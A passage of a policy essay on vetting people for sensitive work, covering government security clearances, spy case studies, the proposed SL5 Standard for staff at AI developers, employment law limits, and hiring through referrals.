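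Suppose 5 of 1,000 people in the field commit a serious breach and their employers report all five. If 1% of the other 995 face a mistaken or malicious accusation, a register of every allegation would list about 15 people, 10 of them innocent. If an independent panel investigated first and threw out nine in ten of the false allegations and one in five of the true ones, the register would list about five people, one of them innocent.

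A list of unproven allegations would therefore probably do more harm than good, but a narrow register of proven or admitted breaches might be useful. The panel should hear the accused person before it adds an entry, and let them appeal and attach a reply. Entries could expire after perhaps ten years, since the risk among advisers had fallen most of the way back to normal by the ninth year. Investigations would take money and time that small nonprofits may not have, and some would end in dispute, as the one into Nonlinear did.

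A register would also need the AI companies to take part. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) examines how "bad" brokers can move from FINRA's oversight into insurance, which has different regulators. A researcher on the nonprofits' register could similarly move to a company that never checked it, and might have access to more dangerous systems there.

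Until a register exists, an employer can, with the candidate's permission, ask each past employer one specific question: "Did you ever find that this person had broken your rules on confidential information?" A refusal to answer may mean only that a settlement forbids the past employer from answering.

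## Government security clearances and the people who betrayed them

Governments can investigate a candidate's past far more deeply than a private employer can, and some have studied the people who betrayed them anyway. But they did not always investigate. In 1940 MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, hired Kim Philby, a journalist who had been working for Soviet intelligence since 1934. Guy Burgess, a friend from Cambridge who was also a Soviet agent, had recommended him. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer who knew Philby's father, asked him about his son's communist views at university. The father dismissed them as schoolboy nonsense, and Vivian took his word for it. Nobody seems to have asked about Vienna, where Philby had married an Austrian communist in 1934. By 1944 he was running the MI6 section that worked against Soviet intelligence.

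Vivian and the father were probably sincere. But Vivian knew Philby's family much better than he knew Philby, and Burgess was lying.

Britain's other safeguard was *negative vetting*, in which MI5, the domestic security service, searched its files for a person's name and reported anything damaging. It found nothing against Philby. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb even though MI5 had reports that he was a communist. He confessed in January 1950 to giving bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. In May 1951 Burgess fled to Moscow with Donald Maclean, a fellow diplomat whom investigators were about to question.

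Fuchs's confession and pressure from the United States pushed the British government towards *positive vetting*, and the flight of Burgess and Maclean strengthened the case for it. Previously, people could be cleared if the files held nothing against them. Under the new system, in force by early 1952, people in the most secret posts also had to fill in a form about their lives and name referees, and officials made inquiries about them.

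### How an American clearance works

The American system follows the same principle and covers roughly four million people. A government agency or a contractor has to sponsor each applicant for a particular job, and the agency rates how much harm someone in that job could do.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. They must list every home and job from the past ten years and answer questions about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, arrests, drug use, debts and some aspects of mental health. Lying on the form is a federal crime, so applicants have more reason to be truthful on it than on a CV.

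Investigators compare an applicant's answers with records from police, courts, credit agencies, employers and universities. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows an agency to let someone start work, and even to grant temporary access to secrets, once the most useful record checks have come back. Agencies take this risk to avoid delay. More than 725,000 investigations were waiting in June 2018, according to MacGlashing's *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, an article sponsored by a company that sells software for managing cleared staff.

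For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator usually also interviews the applicant, then colleagues, neighbours and former spouses, including people the applicant didn't name. The interviews with other people improve on informal references because the applicant has signed a release agreeing to them and the investigator writes down what each person said.

An official called an *adjudicator* then decides from the file. Since June 2017 adjudicators across the government have applied the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive from the Director of National Intelligence. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

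Each guideline explains a worry, then lists facts that could count against a person and facts that could outweigh them. Under finances, unpaid debts and unexplained wealth can both count against an applicant. An applicant with debts can reply that they acted responsibly after a layoff, illness or divorce caused the debts, or that they are keeping to a repayment plan. Allowing these replies answers part of the complaint about employers' credit checks.

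The adjudicator then makes what the government calls a *whole-person* judgment, considering how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, whether they have changed, and whether someone could use it to put pressure on them. Under the directive, this is an overall common-sense judgment rather than a points total, and any doubt counts against the applicant. Besides approving or refusing outright, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning, or approval with an exception when particular precautions can control the risk. A person who is refused can usually ask for a review.

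Some agencies also use a polygraph, which works far less well for screening staff than for investigating a known event. The directive forbids officials to act against someone solely because an examiner concluded that the polygraph charts showed deception.

Applicants who refuse to answer fully and truthfully normally don't get a clearance, even where the truth might have done little harm. Those who correct an omission before anyone confronts them with it can still get one. This approach seems better designed than integrity tests that mark people down for honest admissions, but it works only if investigators have a fair chance of finding out the truth.

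The directive gives no estimate of how strongly any of the 13 concerns predicts betrayal. Officials drew up the list from experience, and two reasonable adjudicators could disagree about the same file.

### How adjudicators handle psychological stability

The directive lists stability first among the qualities to weigh, ahead of trustworthiness, discretion, honesty and judgment. Its guideline on psychological conditions is mostly about behaviour. It lists violent, paranoid, impulsive and deceitful conduct, which an adjudicator can act on without a formal diagnosis. Other concerns include a professional's opinion that a condition may impair judgment, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and failure to follow prescribed treatment. A person can overcome the concern if the condition responds well to treatment and they have kept to it.

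The directive also forbids drawing a negative inference solely from mental health counselling. People filling out the SF-86 have to report hospital stays, court orders and certain serious diagnoses, but not ordinary counselling.

The Defense Department very rarely refuses or withdraws a clearance for psychological reasons alone. By its own count, it decided about 5.4 million cases between 2012 and 2020. About 97,000 raised a psychological issue, and 62 of those, or about one in 1,600, ended in a refusal or withdrawal for that reason alone. The 62 cases leave out anyone who lost a clearance over a psychological concern combined with another problem, such as drinking. They also leave out people who never applied, or who avoided a therapist because they wrongly believed it would end their careers.

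If treatment did cost people their clearances, many would hide their troubles, and an employer would know less about the people it most needed to help. Protecting treatment carries the opposite risk, that a dangerous person keeps their job. Aaron Alexis, who shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had passed repeated background investigations, as Herbig (2017) notes in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*. In the month before the attack, he had consulted medical and security staff about his mental health. The rule protecting counselling didn't stop anyone from acting, since the guideline covers paranoid or bizarre behaviour with or without a diagnosis. It was harder to get what several people had noticed to someone who could suspend his access.

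### The American file on 209 spies

Herbig's report comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. It covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicted, and the rest include people who defected or died before trial. Coders followed a codebook and used press reports, biographies and court papers to record each person's job, clearance, motives and troubles. They didn't interview the spies, and Herbig calls the coders' ranking of motives subjective.

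Of the 209, 138 held a clearance when they began. That doesn't mean clearances are useless, because almost anyone who can reach classified papers has one. Of the 62 who had none, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access. Others got access because classified material was handled carelessly, so denying them a clearance would have done little to protect it. Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington firm that transcribed secret testimony, had no clearance and had spent several years in drug rehabilitation. In 1985 he took home classified pages that he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviets.

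| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Other, including coercion and pleasing someone | 11 | 9 | 8 |

Money was the main motive for about half of the spies. Of the 172 people whose payment is known, 94 received nothing, about half of these because they were stopped before they could hand anything over. Grievance was the main motive for only 27 people but played some part for 59. Coercion played a part in 11 cases. The guidelines repeatedly warn about blackmail, so the low number of coercion cases could mean either that officials worry too much about it or that vetting keeps out people vulnerable to it.

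Herbig also looked for crises in people's lives. She describes a common pattern where a problem builds up over months, then one more blow, such as another lawyer's bill in a divorce, prompts the plan to spy. Sixty-eight of the 209 reportedly had debt problems, 20 had marital problems and 20 had begun an affair. An immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered the spying for 16 people, and a conflict at work or with another person for another 16. These are minimum figures because many sources lacked this information. Only 16 people had reportedly begun to behave very differently before they started spying, so colleagues have few warning signs to notice.

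Several people took their jobs in order to spy, though the report doesn't count how many. Kendall Myers looked for work with access to secrets because Cuban intelligence told him to. He became a State Department analyst, and he and his wife passed information to Cuba for three decades without payment. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985 while still waiting for his clearance, but got no further.

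Clearance checks can catch some applicants who are secretly working for a foreign government. Glenn Shriver, a young American, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers to seek a job in the US government, and the authorities caught him while he was applying to the CIA.

Most of the others probably began spying later. More than half of those who started after 1990 were 40 or older at the time, and 120 of the 207 whose route into spying is known had volunteered. Herbig describes Harold Nicholson, a CIA station chief who began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and blamed a bitter and costly divorce.

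### The British study of insiders

In 2013 Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published the main findings of its Insider Data Collection Study. Researchers collected more than 120 cases from public bodies and private companies and recorded what the insider did, how it began, and what was happening in the person's life and workplace. The most common act was unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information, closely followed by corruption of a process, such as rigging an internal procedure for someone's benefit.

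About 6% of the insiders had joined to do harm. About 76% acted on their own initiative after joining, and outsiders recruited or exploited most of the rest. *Personnel Security*, a leaflet for employers from the centre's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), also describes staff who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties later changed.

Financial gain was the main motive in 47% of the British cases, ideology in 20%, the wish for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or a country in 14%, and revenge in 6%. The share for financial gain is close to the American figure, but the two studies counted different kinds of cases, such as a clerk selling customer records and an analyst spying for Cuba.

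The British researchers also found that employers had often made betrayal easier through weak management, poor auditing and little attention to security. Some of the people also had visible troubles. David Smith, a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin, went to prison in 2023 for passing information to Russia. His wife had moved away, he was drinking heavily and he resented his employer. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, a case study of Smith, advises employers to keep talking to staff during periods of disruption to reduce the risk of disaffection.

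### Ana Montes and Aldrich Ames

Ana Montes was already a Cuban spy when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Marta Velazquez, a fellow student in Washington who already worked for Cuba, had befriended and recruited her in 1984. In March 1985 the two flew secretly to Cuba on false passports, and trainers there taught them to send and receive coded radio messages and gave them practice polygraphs. Montes rose to be the agency's leading expert on Cuba and spied for about 17 years, until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

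Montes spied for Cuba out of conviction, not for pay, so she had no debts Cuba could exploit and no sudden wealth for an investigator to find. When she applied, only Velazquez and a few Cuban officers knew she was a spy. Interviews with the friends she named might have led an investigator to Velazquez, who would have praised her.

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he offered his services to the Soviets in April 1985. He was short of money after a divorce, and his colleagues knew he drank too much. He sold the names of the CIA's Soviet agents, at least ten of whom the Soviets executed. No check at the time of his hiring could have detected his spying, because he began it long afterward.

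In principle, Ames was easier to catch than Montes. While on a government salary, he earned well over a million dollars from the Soviets, paid cash for a house worth about half a million and drove a Jaguar. The finance guideline lists such unexplained wealth as a warning sign, and Herbig's coders found it in 44 of the 209 cases. Yet Ames passed two polygraphs, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. The CIA had most of the clues but was slow to put them together.

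An employer could have caught Montes only by learning something about her before hiring her or by watching what she did with information afterwards, whereas it could have caught Ames by noticing changes in an employee it had long trusted.

### What the files cannot tell an employer

Both studies include only insiders who were caught. Patient, sober spies with no money troubles are harder to catch, so the studies probably make spies look more chaotic than they are. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, an analysis of 148 American cases up to 1998 for the Defense Security Service, reports that more than 42% had abused drugs or alcohol, and that people caught before they passed anything were more likely to be substance abusers than those who succeeded. The rate among all spies, including undetected ones, is therefore probably lower than 42%.

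The British figure of 6% for deliberate infiltrators has the same problem. Infiltrators are trained to avoid notice, as Montes was, and some are probably still working undetected. Good screening would also lower the figure. If vetting turned away every infiltrator, all the insiders on file would be people who changed after joining, and someone might wrongly conclude that pre-hire checks were a waste of money.

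Like private employers, governments never learn how the people they turned away would have behaved, and none would give secrets to a random sample of those people to find out.

The most serious problem for anyone who wants to predict betrayal is that neither study has a trustworthy comparison group of loyal staff. A third of Herbig's spies had trouble with debt. If one cleared person in 10,000 is a spy and 10% of loyal staff have trouble with debt, then about one indebted employee in 3,000 is a spy. If a third of loyal staff have trouble with debt, then debt doesn't help predict who is a spy. Herbig's files aren't enough to tell which case is true.

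Fischer makes a rare attempt to compare spies with cleared staff. In the 148 cases, 39% of the spies had foreign relatives. Fischer calls this substantially higher than the share among cleared staff, but doesn't give that share. In most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and the relative usually lived in or came from a friendly country. This is a weak basis for treating an applicant's family abroad as a danger, especially in a field that recruits worldwide.

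Betrayal is also so rare that it would be hard to measure even with a good comparison. The 138 cleared spies in Herbig's database amount to two a year. Among four million cleared people, that is one in two million each year. Even if 20 times as many went undetected, the rate would be only one in 100,000.

The directive requires agencies to record every exception they grant, and governments could learn more from these records. Researchers could check whether people cleared with an exception later had more security violations, dismissals and arrests than people cleared without one. The US military's findings on felony waivers came from a similar comparison. Such a study wouldn't cover people who were refused clearance, but it would test whether the concerns that adjudicators chose to overlook mattered.

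### Continuous vetting

Until recently, the American government reinvestigated a cleared person only every five or ten years, depending on the level of the clearance. Someone like Ames could go bankrupt, divorce and start spying between two reviews. To catch such changes sooner, the government is adopting *continuous vetting*, automated checks on cleared staff throughout their employment, under a reform programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0 that began in 2018. The checks search criminal, credit, travel and other records, and an arrest or a large unpaid debt triggers an alert. By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared staff.

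Under ODNI's 2024 standards, an agency must enrol a person in continuous vetting as soon as it approves them. Officials must assess each alert, decide whether it needs investigation and reconsider the person's clearance if necessary. They must act immediately on any alert that points to an imminent and serious threat. If someone works for two agencies, one takes the lead and must tell the other about alerts. The programme is also expanding to public trust posts that don't involve secrets.

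As of 2026, the computer system meant to run all this is years behind schedule. MacGlashing reports that the Pentagon first expected to finish it in 2019, paused development in 2024 and now aims for the end of fiscal 2028. Applicants can already submit their forms and follow their cases online, but the harder parts, which continuous vetting depends on, are still missing.

MacGlashing's main example shows a limit of continuous vetting. Joseph Schmidt, an Army intelligence sergeant, left the service in 2020, then offered secrets to China and pleaded guilty in 2025. MacGlashing first presents the case as the gap that continuous vetting should close, but later concedes that the system couldn't have caught Schmidt because he had already left. ODNI's standards require agencies to stop the checks when a person stops working for the government.

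An employee's departure is a dangerous time for an organization. Herbig describes Brian Orr, a computer engineer who lost his access to a military satellite network in 2011, retired, took technical material with him and later sold it to an undercover FBI agent. In a 2025 case that MacGlashing recounts, the government contractor Opexus was dismissing twin brothers in a meeting after learning they had old convictions for fraud and for hacking the State Department. Minutes into the meeting, one of them allegedly used his still-active account to delete dozens of federal databases. A proper background check would have found the convictions before Opexus hired them, and cutting off their access before the meeting would have protected the databases even without that check.

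The checks also miss whatever leaves no record. They might have turned up Ames's cash, but not Montes's political beliefs. Loyalty to another country or cause, which doesn't appear on a credit report, was the main motive for 24 of the 67 Americans in Herbig's most recent group, almost as many as were motivated mainly by money.

The government depends on people to report themselves and one another in such cases. Self-reporting tends to fail when it matters most. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student after meeting her at a conference in 2011. He gave her secrets and changed her name on his disclosure forms to look like a man's.

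In a 1994 national poll, half of Americans said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and half said they would first ask the person to stop. Herbig summarises later focus groups in which participants said they would report conduct clearly connected to security, such as keeping classified papers at home or meeting a foreign intelligence officer. They were much less willing to report drinking, absences or a failing marriage. An employer will probably hear more if it gives staff a short list of specific acts to report than if it asks them to watch one another for signs of stress.

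## Clearance-style vetting proposed for AI developers

AI companies hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want. But according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, companies can't grant security clearances, and their staff can't apply for one on their own. Security specialists and lawyers have therefore proposed ways for companies to do similar vetting, and in June 2026 the White House offered to help. Practitioners adapted these plans from government practice, and the evidence for them is expert judgment. Nobody has yet checked whether staff vetted this way behave better than other staff.

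### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND researchers defined in 2024 for protecting model weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write that a company at this level should be able to resist a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They published version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026, and no company has to follow it. Current best practice at AI developers falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

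Under the draft, a company would assign every job a *sensitivity level* from 1 to 5, based on how much access the job gives to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. This is separate from a security level, which describes a company's defences. The company would review each job's sensitivity level every year.

| Sensitivity level | Checks | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
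| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form, interviews with the person and referees | Also notice of travel, acknowledgment of two-person approval |
| 5 | Disclosure form, interviews with the person and referees | Also special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving |

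The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire but checked only against sources a private company can lawfully use. Someone who lied on the company's form would usually risk only the job, unlike someone who lied on the government's.

### An accountant and a weights custodian

An accountant with ordinary corporate access would be in a level 1 job, while an engineer hired as a weights custodian, one of the few people who handle the weights directly, would be in a level 5 job.

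The accountant and the engineer both fill in the disclosure form. The company also interviews the engineer and people who know her. If either starts before the checks are complete, the company has to add precautions to compensate for the missing information. The accountant then signs a confidentiality agreement and accepts light monitoring, such as periodic criminal record checks. The engineer accepts all the duties in the table, and the company intensively monitors what she does on its most restricted systems.

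Any operation on the weights needs two authorised people, at least one of them a level 5 custodian, so the engineer can't work on them alone. The computers are in "Red Zones", shielded rooms that only people at level 5 may enter without an escort. Two authorised people must be there at all times. If the accountant has to check equipment there, a level 5 colleague stays with him throughout and the company logs what he does.

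The company rescreens the accountant every 18 months and the engineer every 13, so over five years he is rescreened three times and she is rescreened four times. It also rescreens either of them after a worrying alert or a move to a more sensitive job. By comparison, the government now asks cleared staff for an updated questionnaire every five years, on top of continuous vetting.

The two-person rule has the clearest logic in the draft because it doesn't require the company to know who is dishonest. If one custodian in 200 would steal the weights and the company paired people at random, about one pair in 40,000 would consist of two thieves. The chance is much higher if the two are old friends who helped each other get hired. The US government's security catalogue, on which Thiergart and colleagues based their draft, suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

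### Doubts about the draft

The escort rule could be hard to apply. The draft puts every place from which staff can reach the protected network inside a Red Zone, including remote offices where researchers run experiments. Each of those researchers would need either level 5 vetting or an escort, so the company would have to vet much of its research staff to the custodian standard or have its custodians spend their days escorting researchers. A later wording, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, ties the strictest vetting to unescorted access to the smaller areas that hold the weights, which would be easier to staff.

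An accountant with no access to model weights may still need a little vetting because, as RAND points out, research secrets can leak through conversations and visible screens. But if a company collected a private SF-86 from everyone, its records would be very useful to a blackmailer. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records covering more than 20 million people. A company could reduce this risk by asking the accountant for much less information.

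Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough, calling it "inherently limited". Their first open question is whether stopping state spies will require government involvement. They also don't know how to screen people outside the United States to an equivalent standard, or whether the proposed monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws. The later wording describes two paths. In one, the government investigates and decides, which the task force thinks would give the strongest assurance but might need new law. In the other, companies use the private levels, ideally with information from the government.

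The government's automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records, according to Walsh and colleagues. A company can buy reports on the last three, but it generally can't search government files on the first three. Those files are the most likely to help against a foreign intelligence service, though even they would probably have missed Ana Montes.

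### Judging foreign ties by conduct

Many of the people a company would have to vet are foreign. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 proposal on the law and national security website Just Security, cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

In June 2026 their position looked insecure. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it shut the models off worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the restriction on June 30, but it could impose a similar one on another model.

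American export law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Defence contractors and chip makers manage this with *technology control plans*, written rules about who may see what. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt such plans and scale their checks to each person's access:

- Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists.
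- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would get a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would judge them by an adapted version of the government's adjudicative guidelines.

The review of contacts comes from the rules on arms exports. It covers regular travel to certain countries, ongoing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties there, and other behavior that suggests a person might pass technology on. Nationality alone doesn't count against anyone. Just Security also proposes that companies log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

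This seems fairer than a ban, and it puts the most effort where a thief could do the most harm. But it would still burden some nationalities more than others. A Chinese researcher's yearly visits home to her parents would count as regular travel and continuing contact, while a Canadian's would probably raise no questions. Fischer's spy cases suggest that family visits are weak evidence of danger. A reviewer would do better to ask whether a contact has shown interest in the person's work, or whether the person has hidden the contact.

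The law also still restricts access by nationality in the hardest cases. No general licence exception covers Chinese citizens, so a company must apply for a licence for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to refuse applications involving technical data on weapons. Just Security accepts that companies may have to exclude some Chinese staff from tests designed to draw out weapons information, however good those employees' records are.

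### Memorandum 11 and its offer

On June 5, a week before the Commerce Department's letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. One paragraph directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats and testing defences together. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* that the effort is voluntary.

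The memorandum doesn't specify what form the help would take. An agency might search its files for a name, train a company's investigators, or sponsor some of its staff for full clearances. These would affect the people concerned very differently. A file search could be little better than the negative vetting that missed Kim Philby.

The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships. None appears to have announced any help with vetting since then, but agencies rarely advertise this kind of work, so some may have happened without an announcement. The other public step was a voluntary safety pact that AI companies signed at the White House in late September. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* describes it as a 308-word agreement, with few details, to follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams.

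### What employers already do

AI companies publish little about how they screen staff. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and that it has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Anthropic's privacy notice for workers lists background check information among the data it collects but gives little idea of how deep the checks go. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses the company of quietly dropping a commitment to strong protections against insiders at one of the safety levels in its policy.

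OpenAI introduced stricter staff vetting in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources quoted in the Financial Times. But vetting can't make up for loose access. Former employees told reporters for The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that anyone who could open OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many company projects.

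Companies are also hiring counter-intelligence specialists. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that the leading AI firms have only recently begun advertising these jobs openly, and that most pay between $200,000 and about $500,000 a year. A nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen staff may hold some of the same secrets but could hardly afford one such specialist.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more to do so. These specialists should be able to reduce that threat. Catching an impostor is much easier than predicting a betrayal, because the impostor is already lying when they apply. An employer can meet the candidate in person, inspect documents and call a former workplace on a number it found itself. These steps cost little and would be worthwhile for the accountant as well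 as the custodian.

The UK AI Security Institute can go further because it is part of the government, whose vetting service carries out the clearances required for the institute's chemical and biological posts. The British system has several levels, and the UK government added two more to its *Security policy framework* (2014) in 2022. The most thorough, *developed vetting*, includes a long interview and inquiries among people who know the applicant. Clearance usually requires several years of residence in Britain, so the best candidate for a job may be unable to take it if they have just arrived from abroad.

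### What the law allows a private employer to do

An American company that tried to copy a government clearance would run into at least five sets of rules.

The federal **Fair Credit Reporting Act** covers background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm, including criminal and credit checks. The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it may get a report, and must get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights so they can correct mistakes.

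California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. If an outside investigator looks into a candidate, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns. A real spy could learn from the report what the investigators had missed. But nearly everyone flagged by a screen for spies is innocent, and seeing the report may be the only way for them to find out that an investigator has confused them with somebody else.

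The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking applicants to take a lie detector test. A company investigating a particular theft can ask an employee to take one if it reasonably suspects them and they had access to what was stolen. The law therefore still allows companies roughly the use of the polygraph that is best supported by evidence.

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities or mental illness before making a job offer. Between the offer and the first day of work, an employer can ask if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, and it can withdraw the offer only for job-related reasons. Once the person starts work, any medical question has to be job-related and necessary for the business. A private SF-86 that kept the government's questions about psychiatric hospital stays would therefore be unlawful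 on an application form, possibly lawful after an offer, and hard to defend when the company sent it to employees again 13 or 18 months later.

Federal law also bans discrimination by national origin, and in many cases by citizenship. The ban on citizenship discrimination protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but not people on ordinary work visas. Exceptions apply where a statute, an executive order or a government contract imposes a security requirement. The SL5 Standard is none of these, so a company couldn't use it to justify rejecting someone because of where they were born.

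California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so the draft's restrictions on former level 5 staff would probably have to cover secrecy rather than their next job. The state also forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, which makes it risky for a company to ask its own version of the government's questions about allegiance.

### Should the government help?

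The case for government help is that agencies have files that companies lack, and a government requirement could supply the legal basis that a private standard can't. Just Security suggests that an agency could withhold sensitive counter-intelligence information and send the company only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress could override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI roles.

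Companies may also do too little if left alone. RAND notes that competitive pressure raises questions about self-regulation, and Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to make the highest protection available in case the country needs it. Personnel security is one of the programme's five parts.

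Privacy is one objection. If the agency sends only a recommendation, neither a rejected candidate nor the company would know the evidence behind it. An AI researcher would need at least the right of review that people refused a clearance usually have. Without it, a candidate could be rejected on evidence they can't see or contest, as can happen with a bad informal reference, but with the authority of the state behind the judgment.

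Vetting might also lead foreign researchers to leave or never come. Just Security cites a count in which 38% of the researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, and China is trying to recruit such people. Nobody knows how many of them vetting would deter, and the number would depend on the scheme's design. A quick check with a clear answer might even reassure people whose access the government could otherwise cut off overnight, as it did in June. RAND also warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms.

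Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer with good design. The administration that offered to vet AI companies' staff has also fought publicly with one of those companies, Anthropic. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its terms of service, and government lawyers argued in a March court filing that the company posed an "unacceptable risk to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It doesn't list declining help with vetting as a breach, but a company that depends on federal contracts might not feel free to decline.

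An official could punish such a company by delaying its staff's checks or deciding that a researcher who campaigns for stricter AI laws has doubtful loyalties. No published case shows this happening to AI staff. The danger is greater for safety researchers than for most employees because their work sometimes includes criticising powerful companies and governments.

Government help with vetting therefore looks most defensible for a small number of custodians, where a theft would do the most harm and a wrong or biased decision would affect the fewest people. The agency should use published criteria that exclude lawful political activity, and someone outside it should hear appeals. For everyone else, companies can check identities, ask about specific foreign approaches and restrict access without giving the government any names.

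## Hiring through trusted networks

A small AI safety nonprofit can't search government files or afford a counter-intelligence specialist, but its staff know many people in the field. Often someone on the team has worked, studied or lived with an applicant. People who vouch for one another because they know each other or belong to the same community form a *trust network*. Hiring through one is quick and costs almost nothing, but it is much less clear whether it keeps out dishonest people.

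### What a friend knows and what a friend wants

Someone who has worked beside a candidate for two years has seen everyday conduct that a short test can't show. They also have a reason to be careful about whom they recommend, since colleagues will ignore the next recommendation from anyone who vouched for a thief.

This closeness also causes problems. Friends often admire the same qualities in people and miss the same faults, and one may owe the other a favour. They have usually heard the same stories, so a second friend's praise may add little. An infiltrator can exploit these weaknesses, as Burgess did when he recommended Philby to MI6.

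Staking their reputation on a friend makes referrers careful before the hire and gives them a reason afterwards to steer the friend away from trouble. But it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about any trouble they find, which can hurt the employer.

### How well referred people work

*The value of hiring through employee referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) uses personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, although their skills looked much like those of other applicants. Once hired, they were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, but they were less likely to leave, and referred truck drivers had fewer accidents.

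Personnel records can hide the value of a recommendation. If an employer trusts its staff enough to hire recommended applicants with slightly weaker CVs, and the recommendations are accurate, those hires will perform about as well as the others. The records will then show no difference, even though the recommendations were informative. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, think this could explain why one older study found that recommended call-centre workers did better than their colleagues, while another found that recommended bank tellers did worse.

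Pallais and Sands avoided the problem by doing the hiring themselves. In 2013 they hired experienced workers in the Philippines through oDesk, an online freelance marketplace now called Upwork, and asked each to name up to three others who would do a good job. They invited those people and a random sample of other workers to apply, and hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less. They dropped any referred worker who had ever worked in the same room as the referrer, since the referrer might have helped them.

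Four months later, they offered both groups a different job under another firm's name. The job was to answer questions about musicians' Twitter accounts every day for five days, and the referrers had no part in it.

| Outcome in the second job | Referred workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 68% | 51% |
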